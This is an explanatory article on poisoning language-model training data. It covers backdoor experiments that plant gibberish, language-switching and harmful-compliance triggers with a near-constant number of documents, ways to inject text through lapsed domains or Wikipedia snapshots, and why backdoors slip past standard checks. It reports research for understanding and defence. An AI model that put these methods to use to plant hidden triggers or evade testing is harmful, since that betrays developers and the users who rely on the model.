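# Poisoning a language model's pretraining with a near-constant number of documents, and what it means for predictors trained on curated text

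## Next-token training, planted triggers and the scientist-style predictor

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an obvious target because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anybody can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in every size of model they trained. Researchers had long measured the threat as a percentage, assuming that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the text.

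Poisoning with a near-constant number of documents is a problem for anyone who builds chatbots. It poses a different problem for safety proposals that would replace goal-seeking AI with a pure predictor trained on carefully chosen data. One such proposal, Scientist AI, relies heavily on the idea that the training data determine the predictor's beliefs.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the document. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

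The score that training tries to lower is the log loss: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over the training data. For a text of N tokens,

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all the tokens before it).

Log loss heavily penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to a token that then appears. Suppose a document continues with three tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, for an average of 2.23. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of the total. If the model learned to give that token a probability of 0.5, the average would drop to 0.92.

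Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the log loss. In the example it is about 9.3, roughly as uncertain as an even choice among nine tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and log loss as equivalent. Perplexity can also detect gibberish in poisoning experiments. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, counted an output as gibberish when its perplexity under a separate judge model exceeded 100, which loosely means that the judge gave the average token a probability below 1%.

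Nobody has to label the data for next-token training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that each token is the label for the tokens before it, and that during training the model always continues from the real text, not from its own guesses. Whoever writes a document therefore also writes its training labels. The loss contains no term for whether the text is true, sincere or well meant.

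This stage, pretraining, is the first and largest part of building a model. Developers then turn the raw predictor into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Likewise, when an experimenter measures a hidden behaviour straight after pretraining, the result describes only the raw predictor. The finished assistant may or may not keep the behaviour.

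### Why larger models get more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded that the amount of training text should double whenever model size doubles. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using four times as much data and the same amount of computation. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and a model that follows it is called "Chinchilla-optimal".

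The constant ratio comes from a fitted curve. Write the number of parameters as N and the number of training tokens as D. The fit is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Computation grows roughly as N × D. Minimising the loss with that product held fixed gives, when the two exponents are equal,

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α).

The ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so it is the same for small and large models. In practice, the exponents are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to B being about 2.85 times A, with α about 0.35.

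Under this rule, a model of 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. The rule minimises only the compute used in training. Small models also take less compute to run afterwards, so developers now often train them on far more tokens than the rule gives. SmolLM3, a model of about three billion parameters, trained on 11.2 trillion tokens instead of the rule's 60 billion or so. Either way, a modern model trains on so much ordinary text that one might expect a handful of bad documents to have little effect.

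### Triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker has written or altered to change what the model learns. Some poisoning changes the model's behaviour for all users. For instance, Zhang and colleagues planted documents that made models favour one product over another or get a simple factual comparison wrong.

A backdoor is a narrower thing, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a string of characters or some other feature of the input, and the behaviour can be almost anything, such as a burst of gibberish, a leak of the operator's private instructions to the model, or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse. In the threat model of Souly and colleagues, the attacker wants the behaviour to appear reliably when the trigger is present, and wants the model to otherwise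 behave and perform as it would have without the poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because of that second aim. A developer checks a new model by running benchmark questions, sampling its answers and measuring its loss on text held back from training. Unless the trigger appears in that material, these checks won't set off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested models that produced gibberish when given a trigger. Without the trigger, the perplexity of these models' output was indistinguishable from that of clean models.

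Testers are unlikely to find a planted trigger by guessing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible strings of two tokens and a million billion of three, and a tester does not know how long the trigger is or what the planted behaviour would look like. Guessing a similar string helps little, because when Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled the trigger, the behaviour mostly did not appear.

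### How hostile text reaches a training corpus

The crudest way to poison pretraining data is to publish text online. The AI company Anthropic notes in its account of the 250-document experiments that pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write text that a model may later train on. However, the attacker has no guarantee that a crawler will collect the page or that a quality filter will keep it.

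*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do better than wait. The first targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh. Some of the listed domains have lapsed since the list was compiled, and a new owner can serve whatever they like from the old addresses. For two large image collections, control over 0.01% of the data would have cost about 60 dollars.

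The other way is through Wikipedia, which supplies its text to model builders as periodic snapshots. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied, and the copying followed a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated from eighteen months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have ended up in the snapshots. Most of the other language editions they examined looked easier to poison.

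The estimate could be too high or too low. It ignores limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses, which would stop most attackers well short of 6.5%, but it also assumes only one attempt per article. The researchers looked in two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed-domain attack and found none. They warned the maintainers before publishing, and the maintainers of several image datasets added cryptographic checks that expose altered files. The researchers' remedies depend on having a trusted original or someone to review the changes, and a general crawl of the web has neither.

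Zhang and colleagues calculated how much 6.5% of Wikipedia amounts to in Dolma, the open collection of text used to train the OLMo language models. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of Dolma, so an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of the whole through Wikipedia alone. (The product is nearer 0.28%, and the calculation treats a share of articles as a share of tokens, but neither makes much difference.) In a corpus of 260 billion tokens with the same make-up, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens.

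### A share of the corpus or a number of documents

The amount of poison in a corpus can be measured as a rate or a count. The poisoning rate is poisoned text as a share of all training text, and the poison count is the number of poisoned documents seen in training. For a single corpus, the two measures carry the same information, but if the corpus grows while the count stays fixed, the rate falls. Most earlier work used the rate.

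Zhang and colleagues, for example, let their attacker control 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens per trillion, and argued from the Wikipedia figure that this was realistic. They then lowered the rate to 0.001% and found that the gibberish attack still worked, even after assistant training. All their models, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% was always a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the rate or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

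How safe big models look depends heavily on which measure is used. The table applies both measures to the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, using their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Chinchilla-optimal corpus (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | Rate that 250 documents represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
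| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack needs a fixed rate, the third column gives the attacker's workload, which grows more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. For corpora of many trillions of tokens, the attacker would have to place millions of documents without anyone noticing. Scale would then protect models without extra effort from developers. If an attack needs a fixed count, the workload stays the same while the corpus grows and offers more places to insert poisoned documents.

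Needing only a small number of documents may help an attacker less than it seems. Anthropic argues that the harder problem was always getting any chosen text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make the page longer. That is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for a defender, who has to find 250 documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions.

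### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that the most serious dangers of advanced AI come from building systems that pursue goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and assign probabilities to statements but would not act. It could answer scientists' questions and serve as a guardrail on other AI systems, estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The current design, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, aims at a predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers. To that end, the training process may use a fixed dataset and a prior, but the effects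 of the predictor's answers on the world may not feed back into the same training run.

The design trains the predictor toward a posterior target, meaning the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. Bayes' rule gives how far evidence should move a belief. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1% and the evidence is 50 times likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, its probability rises to about 34%. Scientist AI would do this for a vast number of statements at once, after a step called contextualization that records most sources as claims somebody made rather than as facts. The target can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad, but it doesn't depend on any preferences the predictor might have. More computing power should bring the predictor closer to the target.

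A Bayesian predictor updates on forged evidence just as it would on real evidence, unless its prior gives enough weight to forgery. For their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has adversarially curated the observations, and their argument excludes the case where someone engineers the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. A formal safety argument needs some assumptions, and this one is reasonable, but a poisoning attack violates it.

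The poisoning experiments used ordinary next-token models. A Scientist AI would differ from them in what it predicts and in the form of its data, but both learn their probabilities by fitting a fixed body of data that people have collected from outside sources. If that data determines what they learn, how much could a few hundred hostile documents change the result?

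## The experiments that held the number of poisoned documents fixed

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the first pretraining experiments that could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They kept the number fixed while the models and their training corpora grew. The number that was enough to poison a model trained on a small corpus was also enough when the corpus was more than twenty times larger. They then checked the result with less compute, by resuming the training of an existing model and by fine-tuning finished assistants.

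### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The main experiment used models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each with a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data at random. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the optimal amount of text. Across all the models, the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The eight pairings of model and corpus, each with three poison counts, gave 24 configurations. The researchers trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

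The poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, so a model 40% of the way through training had processed about 40% of them, whatever its size. At that point, a 13-billion-parameter model had processed over 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter model, but about the same number of poisoned documents. The researchers could therefore compare the models throughout training, not only at the end.

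The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the Chinchilla-optimal corpus for a 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for a 13-billion-parameter model. The lowest rate Zhang and colleagues had tried was six times the 13-billion-parameter rate.

The researchers used the gibberish attack from that earlier work, partly because they could test for it at any point during pretraining. Some other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only show up reliably after the model has learned to take coding requests.

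To score a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without. The score is the perplexity of the continuations with the trigger minus the perplexity of those without it. For example, if ordinary continuations have a perplexity of 25 and triggered ones 225, the score is 200. The average log loss rises from 3.2 to 5.4 nats, and the typical token's probability falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 225. A rise in perplexity of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and the researchers counted that as a successful attack.

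This score is an average, not strictly an attack success rate. A rise of 200 could come from moderately garbled output every time or from complete nonsense some of the time. The samples the researchers published from a 13-billion-parameter model are complete nonsense, but there are too few to tell how often that happens.

All four model sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. With 250, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The approximate values in this table come from the training curves in Anthropic's account of the Chinchilla-optimal runs.

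| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Model size (parameters) | Progress through training when perplexity began to climb | Poisoned documents met by then | Rise in perplexity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 600 million | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 250 | 2 billion | 45% | about 110 | 400 to 500 |
| 250 | 7 billion and 13 billion | 55% to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 500 | all four sizes | 20% to 25% | about 100 to 125 | 355 to 460 |

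The backdoor developed most slowly and had the weakest effect in the smallest model, even though its corpus had the highest concentration of poison. If clean text diluted the poison, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the hardest to attack. Doubling the number of poisoned documents to 500 made the backdoor appear much earlier in training, but strengthened the final effect only in the smallest model.

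Early in training, the 600-million-parameter model produced high-perplexity text after the trigger, well before it had seen enough poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. Presumably a barely trained small model continues badly after any unfamiliar string. The effect shrank over the next 50 to 100 poisoned documents, and the real backdoor appeared later. A researcher who measured perplexity only once, early in training, could have mistaken the first effect for a successful attack.

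The researchers tried no totals between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the threshold for a whole training run could be anywhere in that range. For the larger models, it may be in the lower half, since perplexity began to climb after 110 to 150 documents. But a full run with 125 documents would differ from the first half of a run with 250, because the 125 would be spread over twice as much text and the last of them would arrive near the end of training, when developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model.

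### Separating model size from the amount of text

In the main comparison, every larger model was also trained on a larger corpus. Developers do train models this way, but it means two effects could cancel out. The extra text might weaken the poison while the extra parameters help the model learn it from fewer examples. Earlier research had found that larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing.

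The runs with half and double the usual text partly address this problem. The 600-million-parameter model's perplexity began to rise sharply after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model needed roughly 100 to 200, with no visible difference between 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens. So at a fixed model size, a fourfold increase in clean text didn't noticeably raise the number of poisoned documents needed.

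Two of these configurations happen to have corpora of similar size. The smaller model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the larger model with half data trained on 20 billion. The larger model seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents. The evidence is thin, with three seeds per configuration and overlapping curves, but it fits the researchers' expectation that larger models will become easier to poison. They did no runs with half or double data at 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the effects of model size and corpus size could still partly cancel at those sizes. That would make little difference to a developer who scales up model and corpus together, because the attacker would need about the same number of poisoned documents either way.

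### A switch from English to German

A small number of poisoned documents may be enough to make a model produce nonsense only because its output is easy to wreck, so the result might not hold for a more specific behaviour. Souly and colleagues therefore planted a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. To do this, the model has to keep writing coherent text in a language that nothing in the prompt calls for.

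The experiments would ideally have used a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. But a raw predictor hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, and the backdoor would only show after safety training. They instead used a backdoor that switches the language of the output. The switch is visible immediately and easy to score objectively, and a more capable model gets no advantage on the test.

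Training many models from scratch was too expensive for this part, so the researchers resumed the original training run of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, partway through and added poison. They could do this because the model's makers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the internal state of the training algorithm. The researchers mostly started from the halfway checkpoint, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. A batch is the set of texts the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, in this case 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

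This time they could measure attack success rate directly, as the share of triggered outputs that switched language. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share when the prompt had a string resembling the trigger. An attacker wants all three close to 100%.

#### Rates from 0.1% to 5%

In one set of runs, the researchers trained for 300 steps and varied the overall poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Those steps cover about 307,000 sequences, of which about 300 were poisoned at the lowest rate and about 15,000 at the highest. When the researchers plotted attack success against the number of poisoned sequences the model had processed so far, the runs fell on nearly the same curve. At a lower rate, the model processed more clean text before reaching a given count, but the attack then worked about as well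 as it had at a higher rate.

This experiment compares rate and count more directly than the main one, because the model and its starting point never changed. But it covers far less training, since 300 steps are about 0.2% of Pythia's full run. Even its lowest poisoning rate was also about 600 times the rate produced by 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus.

#### Poison packed into fewer batches

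The researchers also varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given number of poisoned sequences, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. But the model needed more poisoned sequences in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

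Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one adjustment of the parameters, based on the average over a batch. If 1,024 poisoned sequences make up 50% of each batch they appear in, they span two batches and contribute to two steps. At 10%, they contribute to ten steps, each building on the changes made by the previous ones. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

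The poison in the main experiment was spread so thinly that, with batches of roughly Pythia's size, nearly every poisoned document would have been the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents would then be almost the same as the number of adjustments involving poison, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. It also can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of tokens, because the documents all came from the same length distribution. An attacker with 125 documents of twice the length might or might not do as well as one with 250.

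The distinction has little practical effect in a realistic attack, where hostile pages are scattered over a huge corpus. It would matter if a developer shuffled the data badly or grouped documents from the same website together.

#### Early and late in pretraining

The researchers also tested whether a model trained on more clean text is harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to ten batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences. The first checkpoint had been trained on about 73 billion tokens and the last on about 298 billion. The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, had declined over the original run, so they kept it the same throughout the test to make the comparison fair.

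All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, so four times as much prior clean training gave no visible protection. With the original learning rates, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents of the main experiment. The two behaviours differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is in the direction that the gradient-step hypothesis predicts. The gap also shows why the figure of 250 documents doesn't transfer well from one setting to another. Within each experiment, the amount of poison needed stayed the same as clean text increased, with everything else about the training held fixed.

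#### Side effects

The backdoor was precise in the runs that mixed poisoned and clean sequences, where clean and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high. Fully poisoned batches left clean accuracy intact but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, because the model sometimes switched to German after a lookalike string too. When clean training resumed, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, while the backdoor faded only slowly. This helps an attacker, because the stray activations that might reveal the backdoor disappear first.

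Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning either. A Pythia model trained on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones scored within one percentage point of the original model on eight benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker could also target fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw predictor into an assistant, for instance by working as a contractor who supplies example dialogues. Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of such an attack less than that of poisoning the web.

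At this stage the team could test the behaviour they had ruled out for Pythia. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Each dataset mixed harmless instructions with two equal groups of harmful requests, one without the trigger and answered with refusals, the other with the trigger and answered with compliance. The refusals teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present, so that it still looks safe without it.

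Varying the total size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers ran each setting five times and compared the medians.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, but they could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains the model. They also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Because of the cost, most of the data points for the largest dataset come from a single run.

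Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. The count stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but a developer can change it several-fold by adjusting an ordinary training setting, perhaps without thinking about security. Lowering the learning rate as a defence would also slow the learning of everything else.

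The order of the data also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. At a constant learning rate, poison concentrated at the end also worked, provided there were at least 100 examples. If the learning rate declined towards zero, as it often does in practice, poison at the end had very little effect. The effect of poison at the beginning mostly wore off.

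The researchers were surprised that twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but the same twenty could not at the end. The early backdoor could partly survive the clean examples that followed. Fine-tuning on clean examples apparently made the model more resistant to later poisoning. The researchers had no good explanation for this and called for more work on how the order of training affects poisoning.

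The researchers checked one poisoned Llama model more closely, which had trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, behaved safely on all of those without it, and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. Its benchmark scores had dropped noticeably, from 95% to 75% on an easy science test, but a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without any poison scored 50%. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the fine-tuning data, which contained no multiple-choice questions and so made the models worse at answering with a letter. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the scores are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer comparing the two fine-tuned models would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

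### How constant is "near-constant"?

An appendix to the paper fits formulas to the attack success rates. The researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for one that is both simple and accurate. For the Llama experiments, with n examples in the dataset and β of them poisoned, it produced

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Every additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent 0.86^β by 14%. As the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, and the success rate approaches a ceiling of 86%. To find how many poisoned examples give a chosen success rate A, take logarithms twice and solve for β:

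β = [ln(ln n) − ln(ln(0.86/A))] / 0.151,

where 0.151 is −ln 0.86. Dataset size enters only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ln(ln n) goes from 1.93 to 2.44. Dividing the difference by 0.151 gives 3.4, so a dataset 100 times larger calls for three or four more poisoned examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if only the poisoning rate mattered.

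| Fine-tuning examples | Poisoned examples for 50% success (fitted) | Poisoned examples for 80% success (fitted) | Poisoned examples for 80% if the rate had to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 | 3,000 |

The formula for the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar shape, (2/n)^(0.9^β), and implies that 100 times the data requires about 17% more poisoned examples. Its absolute numbers are less trustworthy. For 1,000 examples, it predicts 80% success at 32 poisoned examples, but the experiments found 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since changing the published 0.9 to 0.94 would raise the prediction to 54. The 17% does not depend on the 0.9.

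The fitted formula for Pythia, (4.7 × 10⁻³)^(0.37^β), does not include dataset size. The paper describes β as the number of poisoned samples, but here it seems to count fully poisoned batches. At β = 4 the formula gives a success rate of 90%, which matches the checkpoint experiment. If β does count batches, the finding that dataset size has no effect in pretraining rests, in this fit, on three checkpoints of one model.

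Souly and colleagues call these results trends, not laws. Many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and small changes in the data or in the permitted mathematical operations can produce a different one. They also used a selection rule that required the formula to include dataset size, so the faint dependence on it in fine-tuning may partly result from the rule, although the Pythia formula evidently leaves dataset size out. The formulas summarize well how flat the curves were, but they are a poor basis for predicting what happens at a billion examples.

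In the main pretraining experiment, 100 poisoned documents always failed and 250 always succeeded across corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range. The number needed therefore grew by less than a factor of 2.5. If that number follows a power of corpus size, the power is below ln 2.5 / ln 43, or about 0.24. The results rule out this attack needing a fixed fraction of the corpus, which would mean a power of 1. The number could still grow slowly, at most as about the fourth root of corpus size, although the training curves show no sign of growth.

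SmolLM3's corpus of 11.2 trillion tokens was about 43 times the size of the largest corpus in these experiments. If the number of documents needed still grew as corpus size to a power below 0.24, the attack would need at most about 625 documents, which one person could write. If the poisoned documents had to make up a fixed share of the corpus, it would need nearly 11,000.

### Replications and criticism

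An independent rerun of the main experiment would be expensive, and none seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a replication in pretraining is Bordt and Pawelczyk's *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). To make such research cheaper, they ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and altered 1.8% of the text in total. In a separate test, they found no evidence that the experiments interfered with one another.

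One of the ten planted two backdoors from Zhang and colleagues' earlier study. Poisoned documents for the gibberish backdoor made up 0.01% of the training data, and those for a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt made up 0.1%. Both backdoors worked, and the model otherwise behaved much like an unpoisoned one. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a model with only 179 million parameters.

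This confirms that other researchers can plant such backdoors in a newer model, and in one trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. It provides little evidence about whether a fixed number of documents is enough, because 0.01% of 210 billion tokens is 21 million tokens, 50 times as much poison as 250 documents contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose their rates to replicate the earlier paper.

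The evidence for a constant count is better in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor that, like the one Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning, makes models comply with harmful requests, but is built differently. They varied the number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset (1,000 to 10,000 examples) and the size of the model (1 billion to 8 billion parameters). The attack started working at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size. This is close to what Souly and colleagues, a separate team, found in their own fine-tuning experiments. However, the datasets in *The 'Sure' Trap* covered only a tenfold range of sizes.

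Some later papers start from the result without retesting it. For example, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, look for an explanation in a small solvable model and check it on image data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) does vary document counts across model sizes, but for a much harder behaviour, and reports that the trigger rarely worked at poisoning rates of 0.01% and below.

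Anthropic announced the work under the headline "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". *Anthropic’s Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that four data points cannot support a universal law. It compares the claim to announcing a new law of gravity after testing between 5 feet 6 and 5 feet 8.

The blog is right about the headline. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't establish a result for "any size". Anthropic says further down the same page that it does not know whether the trend continues in larger models or for more complex behaviours. The comparison with gravity is unfair, though, because the experiments covered a 22-fold range of model sizes and a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, and the idea being tested predicted a large change over that range. Four model sizes are enough to refute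 the claim that the attacker's workload must grow in proportion to the corpus, but too few to establish that it never grows.

The low-stakes behaviours are a more serious limitation than the number of model sizes. Gibberish and a switch of language are easy to teach and detect. The pretraining experiments tested no behaviour that requires the model to reason, plan or choose when to act. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their count is the number that must remain after a developer filters and deduplicates the data. An attacker would have to publish more than that, and how many more depends on the filters.

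It is also unclear how far the result applies to poisoning without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes experiments that planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one name over another in every conversation. In a model of 65 million parameters, preference for the planted name rose by 3 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect at a given rate stayed roughly the same in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The poisoning rate therefore seems a sensible measure for this kind of attack, though it was almost no help in predicting the effect of a triggered backdoor.

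General damage to a model also seems to follow the rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity followed a power of the poisoning rate, and the exponent depended on model size and training time. They planted no backdoor and used much higher rates than the backdoor experiments because they wanted overall quality to suffer. In the backdoor experiments, models trained with 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens still produced normal ordinary output, and the backdoor worked.

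## Why more clean text does not wash out a rare trigger

Log loss largely explains why the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, while the success of some other attacks depends on the poisoned fraction of the training data. A model trained on log loss learns how often each continuation follows a given kind of context, and text without the trigger provides no evidence about what follows it.

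The loss can be split up by context. Suppose a context c occurs n times in the training data, and token x follows it n_x times. That context adds

−Σ n_x log P(x | c)

to the total loss, and the lowest value comes from setting P(x | c) to n_x / n, the observed frequency. A billion extra documents that never contain c add terms for other contexts and leave this one unchanged.

Almost every long context occurs only once, so a network has to generalise from features that contexts share, such as a trigger. If gibberish followed the trigger in 250 documents and ordinary text never did, the best prediction after the trigger is gibberish, however large the rest of the corpus is.

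### A counting model

Let k be the number of poisoned documents, and m the number of clean documents that happen to contain the trigger and continue normally. A standard Bayesian estimate of the probability that the planted behaviour follows the trigger is

(k + a) / (k + m + a + b).

The prior weights a and b work like documents read before training began, a of them showing the planted behaviour and b showing normal text. If a = 1 and b = 99, the estimate starts at 1%. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a language model.

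With 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones containing the trigger, the estimate is 251/350, or about 0.72. The formula doesn't include corpus size, so the estimate is the same for 12 billion tokens and 260 billion. With 10,000 clean documents containing the trigger, the estimate falls to 251/10,350, or about 0.024.

So corpus size matters only if m grows with it. At an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per clean document, the smaller corpus in the table has 12 million documents and the larger one has 260 million.

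| Clean documents containing the trigger | Estimate with 250 poisoned documents, 12 billion tokens | Same, 260 billion tokens | Poisoned documents needed for an estimate of 0.5, 12 billion tokens | Same, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 | 0.72 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.72 | 0.71 | 98 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 | 0.41 | 110 | 358 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1,298 | 26,098 |

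If clean text never or hardly ever contains the trigger, the attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents in both corpora. If one clean document in 10,000 contains it, that number grows about twentyfold, nearly as much as the corpus does, and the poisoning rate becomes a better measure than the document count. The same should hold for a false claim about a subject that many clean documents discuss, because those documents act as evidence against the claim. These predictions are inferences from the formula, and no published experiment seems to have varied how common a trigger is in clean text while holding everything else fixed.

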